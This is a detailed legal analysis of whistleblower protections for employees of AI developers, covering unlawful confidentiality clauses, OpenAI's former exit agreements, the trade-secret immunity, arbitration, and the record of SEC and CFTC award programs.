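Some agreements forbid disclosure to any outsider, with no exception for regulators. The investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million over such agreements, Legal Dive reported. In June 2024, the CFTC (2024) brought its first case under its own rule, against the commodities trader Trafigura, whose agreements also lacked an exception for regulators. Two companies that the SEC penalised in September 2024 had allowed consultants to give information to regulators only when the law compelled it, according to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower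 enforcement actions against seven companies*. That exception did not cover tips, which are voluntary. AI developers use many outside consultants, and Davis Polk warns that the lawyers who review consulting agreements may not know the rule.

Other agreements let people report but make them give up any award. The SEC (2023) objected to this at Monolith Resources, a private energy company, because Congress had created awards to encourage people to come forward. All seven companies in the September 2024 group had similar clauses, as did Foot Locker. According to *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees gave up any award in return for severance pay. The agreement expressly allowed them to take part in SEC investigations, but the agency still found a violation.

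Finally, some companies have made departing employees state that they have not filed a complaint. An employee who has already gone to the SEC must then lie, refuse to sign and lose the severance pay, or reveal the report. The property company CBRE used such a statement from 2011 to 2022, according to the SEC (2023). In 2015 it added a sentence allowing employees to file complaints, but the law firm Davis Polk explains that this did not fix the problem, because the sentence covered future complaints rather than the past ones the statement was about. Some of Acadia Healthcare's agreements went further by also requiring employees to ask an agency to drop any complaint it took up, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024).

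| Company | Date | What the agreement did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Required permission to discuss an internal investigation | $130,000 |
| Activision Blizzard | February 2023 | Required notice of SEC requests for information | $35 million, including a separate disclosure violation |
| Monolith Resources | September 2023 | Made employees give up awards | $225,000 |
| CBRE | September 2023 | Made employees state that they had filed no complaint | $375,000 |
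| D.E. Shaw | September 2023 | Forbade disclosure, with no exception for the SEC | $10 million |
| Trafigura (CFTC case) | June 2024 | Forbade disclosure, with no exception for regulators | $55 million, including penalties for fraud and manipulation |
| Seven companies | September 2024 | Made people give up awards | About $3 million in total |
| Two Sigma | January 2025 | Made employees state that they had filed no complaint | $90 million, including a separate violation |
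| Foot Locker | May 2026 | Made employees give up awards | $148,000 |

The largest penalties are a poor guide to the penalty for an unlawful confidentiality clause alone, because they also cover other misconduct. Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades using computer models, was also penalized for failing to fix known weaknesses in those models, according to the National Law Review.

Penalties were usually small when the clause was the only violation. In the September 2024 group, they ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia, according to ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. Acadia's penalty works out to $9,000 for each of its 154 faulty agreements. Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement, a rate that Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests could become a benchmark. The cases differ somewhat,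 because some of Acadia's agreements banned complaints altogether, but a large AI developer could easily afford either rate.

### Whether an unused clause impedes anyone

In most of these cases, the agency had no evidence that the company had enforced the clause or that anyone had stayed silent because of it. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, thought this went too far. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Trafigura* (2024), she supported the rest of the settlement but argued that signing an agreement is not an "action" to impede anyone. The CFTC's rules generally define an action as a court or administrative proceeding. She also argued that if the agreement alone broke the rule, the rule would not need to mention enforcing it.

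Her first argument is weak. The definition makes sense for deciding which cases can lead to an award, but a threat to enforce an agreement isn't a proceeding, and the rule expressly covers threats. Her second argument is stronger, though "including" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. She had a better point in complaining that the CFTC had never told companies that their agreements needed an exception for regulators, though companies have had notice since the Trafigura case.

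A rule that applied only after a company sued or threatened someone would also be least likely to reach the clauses that deter employees most effectively. An employee who reads that disclosure may lead to dismissal will often say nothing, so the company never has to enforce the clause.

Some lawyers also question whether Congress gave the SEC the power to make Rule 21F-17. According to the National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024), a federal court in New York has rejected that challenge. But the companies in the table all settled, so courts have rarely examined the SEC's reading of the rule. A developer willing and able to pay for litigation could challenge the rule in court.

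### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's agreements were much harsher than Foot Locker's. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. Even those who signed could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they later broke the agreement. According to AIWI, such terms appear to have been common at OpenAI since 2017.

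The practice stayed hidden for years because the secrecy clause barred those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, described his decision in an online comment on May 11, 2024. Six days later, Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements on the news site Vox.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed it to do so. Vox later reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about these provisions and signed off on them.

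The company then told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and to release people who had already signed, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. By AIWI's count, five former employees have said publicly that OpenAI released them. One estimate is that more than 500 people may have signed.

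Anthropic had used such terms too. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that its standard severance agreements had included a ban on criticism. He said that Anthropic had begun removing the ban on June 1, would not enforce it, and would let people who had signed it disclose that they had.

### The complaint to the SEC

Kohn's law firm filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On July 1, 2024, the firm sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC chair. Senator Grassley's office also received the letter, and the *Washington Post* published it that month.

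Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four violations alleged in the letter:

- The ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up whistleblower awards.

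Earlier cases support most of this list. KBR required consent, Monolith made employees give up awards, and D.E. Shaw's agreements had no exception for the SEC. The secrecy allegation is also reasonable, because an employee who can't mention an agreement can't report that it is illegal. Being a private company would not have been a defense for OpenAI, since Monolith was private too. If the letter described the agreements accurately, OpenAI almost certainly broke the rule as the SEC has interpreted it. The agreements attached to the complaint are not public, so outsiders cannot check all four points.

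The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause. They also wanted OpenAI to tell current and former employees that they were free to report violations, and to pay a substantial fine even if it had already corrected the agreements. And they asked the SEC to pay awards to people who report illegal agreements.

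OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure process. This was a partial answer, because a policy does not necessarily help someone who has signed a contract that contradicts it, and OpenAI did not publish its policy until that October. Correcting an agreement later also does not undo a violation. KBR and Foot Locker both changed their agreements and still paid penalties.

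In July, five senators wrote to ask Altman whether OpenAI had removed the penalties for employees who raise concerns. In August, Grassley asked him how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, which would have shown how the consent clause worked in practice.

The SEC told reporters that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. As of early December 2026, it had brought no publicly known case against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency may have closed the matter quietly or may still be investigating. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so its deadline for agreements from the spring of 2024 would be the spring of 2029.

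Even a successful case might not cost OpenAI much. If 500 people signed faulty agreements, the Foot Locker rate would produce a penalty of $500,000 and the Acadia rate $4.5 million. The SEC pays awards only when the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, so at the Foot Locker rate the people who filed the complaint would receive nothing. The publicity in May 2024 led OpenAI to change its agreements within days, and probably had more effect than either penalty would have had.

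### What a company can still forbid

Rule 21F-17 protects contact with the SEC. OpenAI could therefore have kept the ban on public criticism that caused the outrage over its exit agreement without violating the rule, as long as the agreement clearly allowed reports to the SEC and did not restrict whistleblower awards. Under the same conditions, a confidentiality agreement can forbid employees to talk to journalists, academics or outside safety evaluators without breaking the rule.

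The rule also covers only possible securities violations. Suppose a tester knows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the company has not misled anyone about it. The tester can still write to the SEC, but would have a harder time arguing that the rule prevents the company from enforcing its agreement. The rule does not cover a report of the same danger to another federal agency.

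California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It forbids developers of frontier models to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports of catastrophic risk that the law protects. This protection extends to reports of dangers that break no law, but again not to disclosures to the press. S. 1792, a bill in Congress, would make waivers of its protections unenforceable.

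An employee who signs an illegal agreement usually can't sue the company over it. Section 21F gives whistleblowers a right to sue employers who retaliate, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, but Rule 21F-17 mentions no right to sue, and only the SEC has enforced the rule. A tester who stayed silent for two years because of a clause like KBR's could report the clause but not expect damages.

The rule is more useful as a defence. If a company sued the tester for sending confidential test results to the SEC, the lawsuit could itself be an illegal attempt to enforce the agreement. The tester could also rely on section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act, which voids any contract term that requires someone to waive compliance with the Act or its rules.

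### The immunity for trade secrets

Much of what an AI company employee knows is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and model weights usually qualify, and unpublished test results may. Disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit and, in serious cases, to prison.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

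The immunity covers more recipients than Rule 21F-17 does. For example, a tester could give secret test results to the California Attorney General to report a suspected breach of SB 53. The immunity also protects contractors and consultants. A separate provision lets someone who sues over retaliation use a trade secret in the case if they file any document containing it under seal, so the public can't read it.

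But the immunity would not cover sending the results to METR, which is neither a government official nor a lawyer. An employee who sends the same file to the SEC and to a reporter is immune only for the disclosure to the SEC, and the disclosure to the reporter could make it harder to show that the employee went to the SEC solely to report a violation. The section also refers only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. The employee would then also need Rule 21F-17 or a similar protection.

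The immunity also does not always end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued a manager who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The manager said he wanted to report wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because the court did not yet know what was in the documents or how he meant to use them.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires employers to mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee about confidential information, or to refer there to a policy that does. Kohn's firm listed the Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements might violate. The consequence of leaving out the notice is modest. The employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who never received the notice. A company that lost $1 million through a deliberate theft could normally ask for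 up to $2 million more, but without the notice it could recover only the $1 million.

### Copying company files

Evidence makes a tip much stronger, but employees can no longer collect it after losing their jobs, which tempts people to copy files while they still have access. None of the federal programs gives them a general right to do so. The trade secret immunity expressly does not excuse unlawful access to material, and Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC, not how someone obtained a document.

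In 2011, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Mary Cafasso had broken her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of data from her employer, a unit of the defence company General Dynamics. She copied the data after learning that her job would disappear, and she believed that the company was defrauding the government. She argued that public policy should protect people who gather evidence of fraud, but the court said that even if it accepted this principle, the protection would not cover such "vast and indiscriminate" copying. An employee would have to explain why taking particular documents was reasonably necessary.

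A more careful employee has a better chance. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank called BofI, copied documents and reported suspected wrongdoing to regulators. The bank sued him for taking them. In 2017, a federal judge refused to throw out his defence that whistleblower laws justified what he did. In 2022, nearly seven years into the litigation, a jury awarded him $1.5 million on his own claims against the bank.

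How the employee reached the file also matters. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law by misusing information that they are entitled to access on a computer system. Someone who opens a folder that is off limits to them may break it. They could also lose a whistleblower award, because under the CFTC's *Whistleblower Rules* (2020), information does not count towards an award if a US court finds that the whistleblower obtained it by committing a crime. The SEC has a similar rule.

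Suppose the tester has normal access to a log showing that nobody ran the required test, and to the manager's email approving the release. Giving copies of both to a lawyer, who passes them to the SEC, would be fairly easy to defend. Copying the whole testing database would be harder to defend, particularly if it contained instructions for making a weapon or details of the company's security. Having that copy might also put the public at risk if someone stole the tester's laptop. It is often safer to copy nothing and tell the SEC which documents exist, who wrote them and where the company keeps them. The agency can then demand them, and destroying them to obstruct an investigation is a crime.

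Careless copying can also weaken a retaliation claim. A company that wants to fire a whistleblower can cite a large download from the week before the report as its reason. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company would still have to prove that it would have fired someone else for the same download.

### Forced arbitration

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Arbitration is often faster and cheaper than a trial. It is also usually confidential, and the loser has almost no right to appeal. The confidentiality may matter most to a company accused of punishing someone for a safety warning.

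Whether an arbitration clause binds a whistleblower depends on which law they sue under. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Commodity Exchange Act make such clauses unenforceable, but section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act does not. In *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014), the Third Circuit concluded that Congress deliberately left a ban on these clauses out of section 21F, because Dodd-Frank added one to other whistleblower laws. Khazin therefore had to arbitrate his section 21F claim. The Second Circuit reached the same result in 2019. Neither decision binds courts in California, but the wording of the statute makes both hard to dispute.

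An employee with claims under both Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley may have to pursue the first in arbitration and the second in court. Trevor Murray first sued UBS under Dodd-Frank, and in 2014 a judge sent that claim to arbitration. He won his jury verdict under Sarbanes-Oxley. A tester at Anthropic with an arbitration agreement could face the same split, and could win Dodd-Frank's double back pay only in arbitration.

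Employees of private developers are worse off, because they usually have no section 806 claim that could stay in court, and their claims under California's section 1102.5 may have to go to arbitration. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrides it. A tester at OpenAI who signed a valid arbitration agreement might therefore never get a public hearing.

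An arbitration agreement does not affect an employee's tip to the SEC. The SEC isn't a party to the contract, so it can investigate and bring a public case whatever the employee signed. Some agreements let new employees opt out of arbitration within a few weeks of joining, though few notice the option.

### Rewriting a faulty clause

An AI developer might put this clause in an exit agreement:

> I will not disclose confidential information about the Company's models, including safety test results, to anyone outside the Company without written permission from the Legal Department. I confirm that I have made no complaint about the Company to a government agency. I give up any payment I might receive because of a government investigation of the Company.

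The first sentence requires permission, as KBR's agreement did, and has no exception for regulators, like D.E. Shaw's. The second has the same fault as CBRE's release, and the third makes the employee give up awards, as Monolith and Foot Locker did.

The company can delete the last two sentences, which protect no legitimate secret. It can keep the first if it adds an exception:

> I will not disclose confidential information about the Company's models, including safety test results, to anyone outside the Company without written permission from the Legal Department. This does not apply when I report a possible violation of law to a government agency or to Congress, or when I help with an official investigation. In those cases I may share relevant confidential information without permission and without telling the Company before or afterwards. I may keep any award. Federal law also protects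 me from trade secret liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for disclosing it in a court document filed under seal.

KBR took the same approach in its corrected statement. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the statement told employees that they could make a report without authorisation and without notifying the company.

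Under the new clause, the tester can tell the SEC that the annual report describes a test nobody ran, and give it the results that prove this. The clause still forbids giving those results to a newspaper or a competitor. It also doesn't clearly allow the tester to report a danger that breaks no law. A developer could allow this by adding "or a serious danger to the public" after "a possible violation of law". In California, a large developer needs similar wording for the employees SB 53 covers.

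The company must also deal with people who signed the old version, since a new template does not release them. KBR agreed to contact employees who had signed its earlier statement, and CBRE notified more than 100,000 people worldwide. A former tester who is never notified may still believe they could lose their shares for calling the SEC.

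## How often the agencies act on tips and pay for them

An employee who writes to the SEC or the CFTC in time is protected from retaliation even if the agency does nothing with the tip, but an award depends on the agency winning a case and collecting money. Most tips never lead to an award, and whistleblowers who get paid usually wait years.

### From a tip to a payment

A tester who wants an award must use the agency's tip form or online portal and declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. A lawyer can file for an anonymous client but must verify the client's identity and keep a signed copy of the form.

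The tip must be voluntary. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency denies awards to people who came forward only after it, or certain other authorities, had asked them about the same subject. If a congressional committee investigating a model's release questions the tester in May, a tip to the SEC in June probably comes too late for an award. Questions from the company's own lawyers do not make a later tip involuntary.

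The information must also be original, which means it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the agency doesn't already have it from someone else. An engineer who reports seeing an empty test log provides original information, but forwarding a newspaper article about skipped tests doesn't count. An outsider might also qualify by comparing a developer's system card with its annual report and finding a contradiction that nobody had noticed.

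Finally, the tip must lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Usually this means the tip caused staff to open an investigation or substantially helped an existing one. The SEC rejects claims when its enforcement staff never received the tip or didn't use it, so even an accurate, well-documented tip may earn nothing.

When a case passes the $1 million threshold, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. The deadline applies even during a government shutdown, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. The CFTC (2017) also allows 90 days and will not pay for a related case if the SEC has already paid the same person for it.

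The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) describes how the agency then decides a claim for an award. Its whistleblower office studies the claim and recommends an award or a denial. A panel of three to five staff members makes a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest in writing. The panel's final proposal takes effect unless a commissioner asks within 30 days for the full Commission to review it. Claimants can challenge the size of a CFTC award in court, but not the size of an SEC award.

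### How much a case is worth to the whistleblower

If a tip leads to a $20 million penalty and the company pays in full, the award is between $2 million and $6 million. If two whistleblowers qualify, they share the award. The money comes from a fund that earlier offenders have paid into, so an award does not reduce what investors get back.

If the SEC orders the company to stop making a false safety claim but imposes no large penalty, the tester gets nothing. The SEC's cases against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto Automation over false AI claims would have been too small for an award. By contrast, a whistleblower whose tip had led to Boeing's $200 million settlement over the 737 MAX would have received $20 million to $60 million. Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of the award, so a tester whose case is unlikely to produce a penalty may also struggle to find a lawyer.

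An award is a percentage of what the agency collects. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC approved an award for someone who had saved its staff considerable time, but paid nothing because it had collected nothing. The risk that the agency collects nothing is greater with a failing start-up than with a company worth a trillion dollars.

Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent of collected sanctions if that would come to $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply to people who took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system, and the SEC can set it aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help. Awards reach the $5 million limit at about $16.7 million in collected sanctions, so a larger penalty can lead to a smaller award. A tester whose tip leads to a $16 million penalty can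 normally expect $4.8 million. If the penalty is $20 million, the presumption no longer applies, and the tester gets $4 million if the SEC awards 20 percent.

When setting awards in larger cases, the SEC considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped its staff. It may also pay more to someone who used the company's internal reporting system, but at a private developer, the retaliation rules favour writing to the SEC first.

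In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

### People who cannot collect or have to wait

The SEC's rules exclude several groups from awards, mostly people whose jobs involve finding or handling misconduct. Companies need such people to fix problems internally, and colleagues might tell them less if they stood to make millions by going to the government. The main exclusions are:

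- directors and officers, if someone else told them about the misconduct or they learned of it through the company's internal reporting system
- employees whose "principal duties involve compliance or internal audit responsibilities", and outside firms that the company hires for that work
- people at firms that the company hires to investigate possible violations of law
- lawyers, for most of what they learn from representing a client
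- people convicted of a crime connected with the case

The CFTC took the SEC's rules into account when it wrote its own in 2011, and its exclusions are similar.

A chief scientist who saw colleagues skip a test could still qualify, because the scientist did not learn of it from someone else. A manager who approved the release might also qualify if no court had convicted them, but the award would probably be smaller and would not include a share of any penalty the manager had to pay.

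Neither agency appears to have ruled on whether safety testers count as compliance staff, but the answer probably depends on the job. A tester who measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon is doing technical work on a product, like an engineer who crash-tests cars, and should be eligible for an award. An employee who mainly confirms that the company has run every test its safety framework requires has a weaker case. At large developers, such checks are now partly a matter of legal compliance under California's SB 53. That employee could lose an award worth millions of dollars if their job description mentions "compliance."

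The exclusion would probably cover an outside evaluator that a developer hires to audit its compliance with SB 53. It probably would not cover one that studies why a model behaved dangerously, unless the developer had hired it to find out whether anyone broke the law.

These exclusions affect only awards. A compliance officer who writes to the SEC is still protected from retaliation.

Officers and compliance staff can still get an award if they wait 120 days after telling their supervisor, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or the board's audit committee before going to the SEC. They can go sooner if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or that a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the financial interests or property of the company or its investors.

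The agencies have paid people under these exceptions. In 2014, the SEC awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had waited 120 days while the company did nothing. In 2015, it awarded about $1.5 million to a compliance officer who had acted to prevent substantial injury. The CFTC made its first two awards under its own 120-day rule in 2024 (CFTC, 2024).

During the 120-day wait, a compliance officer at a private company may have to choose between protection from retaliation and an award. Suppose an officer at OpenAI reports a false statement to the chief legal officer on March 1, 2027. The 120 days end on June 29. If the officer waits until then to write to the SEC, the SEC program provides no protection from retaliation in the meantime. Writing to the SEC on March 1 would secure that protection but might forfeit the award. At a listed developer, section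 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley would protect the officer during the wait.

The substantial-injury exception covers harm to money and property, not to public safety. A compliance officer who thinks a model could kill thousands of people would therefore have to argue that the disaster would also ruin the company, which would often be true for a leading developer.

### The SEC's record since 2024

The table shows tips and awards for both programs. Federal fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, 2026.

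| Fiscal year | Tips to the SEC | SEC awards | Tips to the CFTC | CFTC awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000, including more than 14,000 from two people | Over $255 million to 47 people | 1,744 | $42 million in 15 awards |
| 2025 | About 27,000, including about 12,000 from the same two people | Over $60 million to 48 people | 1,697 | $4.6 million in 3 awards |
| 2026 | No full-year figure | Over $88 million to 25 people by August 10 | 360 in the first quarter | Over $150 million in 10 awards from July to September alone |

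Excluding the two prolific senders, tips to the SEC rose by more than a third, from roughly 11,000 in fiscal year 2024 to 15,000 in fiscal year 2025. Those senders' tips obscure the increase in the SEC's overall figures. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results* gives a total of 53,753 for 2025, but that includes ordinary complaints and referrals from other bodies.

In the same year, the SEC granted awards in 31 cases, or about one for every 500 tips, excluding those from the two senders. This ratio is only a rough guide to a tip's chances, since the awards went to people who had sent their tips years earlier. Many tips also come from people who lost money in a scam and know little about who ran it. An employee with an internal email that contradicts a public filing should have a much better chance of an award.

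The SEC denied award claims from 275 people in fiscal year 2025, more than five for each person it paid. Some of these claims were hopeless, and the agency barred five people from the program for repeatedly filing frivolous ones.

SEC whistleblower awards have fallen sharply since fiscal year 2023, when they totaled about $600 million, although a single award of $279 million accounted for nearly half of that. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes that year's $255 million as the third-highest annual total. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the fiscal year 2025 total was the lowest since 2017, and that the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal year 2026.

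After these denials, the SEC awarded more than $50 million to one person in April 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that this award and two others, of $20 million and $7 million, made up nearly 90 percent of the money awarded in fiscal year 2026 by August 10. The headline is misleading because the average award was higher than in the year before, and is low only if the three largest awards are excluded. But 14 of the 25 recipients got less than $500,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

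A staff shortage may have contributed to the decline. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the SEC lost 17 percent of its workforce in fiscal year 2025. A lack of money does not explain the decline, since the SEC's award fund held $318.5 million at the end of that year. The firm also cites an SEC estimate that pending cases could produce between $218 million and $655 million in future awards.

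The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). It also closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case, a figure it had never published before. The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in monetary orders, but $14.9 billion of that came from one old fraud, the Stanford Ponzi scheme. The number of new cases therefore matters more than the dollar total to someone filing a tip today.

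### The CFTC's record

The CFTC program is much smaller. Between its first award in 2014 and the end of 2025, the agency made 73 awards totaling more than $395 million. Two of them, including one of about $200 million in 2021, accounted for 56 percent of the money. Most recipients got $2 million or less.

Whistleblowers are nevertheless important to the agency's work. About 42 percent of its enforcement actions in fiscal year 2024 involved one.

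The CFTC admits that it is slow to make awards. Since 2012, successful claimants have waited an average of more than two and a half years after the claim deadline for an award. Suppose an employee reports false GPU rental prices in January 2027, the agency wins its case two years later, and the claim deadline falls in April 2029. With an average wait, the award would come in late 2031, nearly five years after the tip. The SEC's latest annual report gives no comparable figure.

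CFTC whistleblower awards fell sharply in fiscal year 2025, although the number of tips barely changed. Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* quotes Stephen Kohn as saying the program was "in crisis", since it had $212 million available and had paid out only $4.6 million. Constantine Cannon reports that the agency then made awards of $1.8 million in December 2025, an undisclosed amount in April 2026, and $8 million in June 2026.

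Payments recovered quickly after that. In September 2026, the CFTC announced ten awards totalling more than $150 million since July, according to Newsroom America. Later that month, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reported a slightly higher count. Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026) reported that 14 people shared more than $11 million in November for helping the agency stop a large fraud. Kohn's criticism was fair in January, but now that the program has paid more than $150 million in a quarter, the long wait is a more lasting concern than a failure to pay.

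### The dispute over incentives

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, thinks the agency used to reward its staff for the wrong things. Gibson Dunn quotes his favourite management saying, "you get what you measure". In his view, staff who get credit only for bringing cases will be reluctant to drop weak ones and tempted to stretch the law. His remarks concern the agency's own lawyers, but they also affect whistleblowers, who get no award unless the agency brings a case. In releasing its 2025 results, the SEC described some of its earlier cases as showing "a bias for volume of cases brought", as quoted in Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*.

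Kohn argues that small awards and "overly technical denials" are "self-defeating", because senior insiders risk their careers by reporting and need the prospect of a large payment. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, a former head of the SEC's whistleblower office, was less critical and saw "reason for cautious optimism". Both men represent whistleblowers and benefit from a generous program, so McKessy's optimism may be stronger evidence than Kohn's criticism.

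The fall in awards is weak evidence about Atkins's policies, because awards in 2025 mostly rewarded tips from years before he took office. The drop in new cases is stronger evidence, and it will probably reduce awards towards the end of the decade. A tester's tip could still fit the agency's current priorities, because Atkins says he has moved resources towards fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, and deliberately lying to investors about a safety test is fraud. But he also wants to hold individuals responsible, and individuals can seldom pay penalties as large as a company's.

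The SEC has no publicly known proposal to change its award rules. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlights plans on executive pay, brokers' records and cryptocurrency, not whistleblowers. Some undated law-firm articles describe a "proposed" power to reduce very large awards, but they refer to a 2018 proposal. The current rules bar the SEC from using an award's large size as a reason to lower the percentage.

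In June 2026, the CFTC proposed to copy the SEC's presumption of 30 percent for awards of $5 million or less, and it adopted the rule change on September 11. Smoak (2026), in *CFTC Adopts 30% Presumption for Whistleblower Awards Under $5M*, says the agency relied heavily on comments from Constantine, the whistleblower law firm that published the article.

The presumption is mainly meant to speed up decisions. Staff had been spending as much time choosing an exact percentage for a small award as for a large one, and claimants who got less than 30 percent often had a reason to contest it. The change should also free staff to work on larger claims. About 82 percent of past CFTC awards were $5 million or less, and applying the presumption to all of them would have cost less than $4 million extra over 12 years. After the SEC made the same change, the share of its smaller cases that received the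 maximum rose from 46 to 89 percent.

On July 30, 2026, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic Senator John Fetterman introduced the *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026*. According to Phillips & Cohen's *Senate Bill Would Strengthen CFTC Whistleblower Program*, the bill would generally give the CFTC a year to make a preliminary decision on a claim and another year to make a final decision. It would also count money recovered through bankruptcy towards awards and fund the whistleblower office permanently. The office's funding was due to expire in September 2026, though the agency was still making awards in November.

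The bill's most valuable change for employees may be to retaliation law. It would protect people who report a commodities violation only to a supervisor, and it would double their back pay. An employee who found false GPU prices could then tell the compliance department first and still be protected from retaliation.

### What the agencies could do about a dangerous model

The SEC is good at establishing what a company knew and when. It can demand documents and make people testify under oath, so it could obtain the empty test log and the manager's email. It also has a unit of about 30 specialists, set up in 2025, whose work includes fraud involving AI. It would still need outside experts to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

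The SEC's remedies mostly concern money and company statements, and none of the measures described here takes a model off the market. The SEC can fine the company, ask a court to bar an executive from running a listed company, and require the company to hire an independent consultant to check its future disclosures. It can also suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days if investors lack accurate information. A suspension would put heavy pressure on a listed developer, but the SEC normally uses this power against small, obscure companies.

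The CFTC can do even less about most AI dangers. One exception is an AI agent that manipulates futures prices, because the CFTC could ask a court to stop the owners from using it to trade.

Either agency could pass a tip to a better-equipped part of the government. The securities statute lets the SEC share a whistleblower's information with the Justice Department and other regulators without making it public, but only when the SEC decides that sharing it is necessary to carry out the statute and protect investors. If the tip describes a model that helps people make biological weapons, an official would probably find a way to pass it on quickly, but a tester worried about next week's release can't count on that. Contacting a national security agency as well would be faster, although the SEC program's protection might not cover that second report.

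No award to an employee of an AI developer is publicly known, but one could exist, because the SEC does not name the whistleblower or the company when it announces an award. The $50 million award in April 2026 went to someone who helped expose a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). That description could fit a tip about exaggerated claims about an AI product, but it is broad enough to fit a tip about almost any other business.

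Such an award is unlikely to have been made yet. The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims only in March 2024. An OpenAI employee who sent the SEC a tip in June 2024, when the Right to Warn letter appeared, could easily still be waiting for a decision, even if the agency had opened an investigation that same week.
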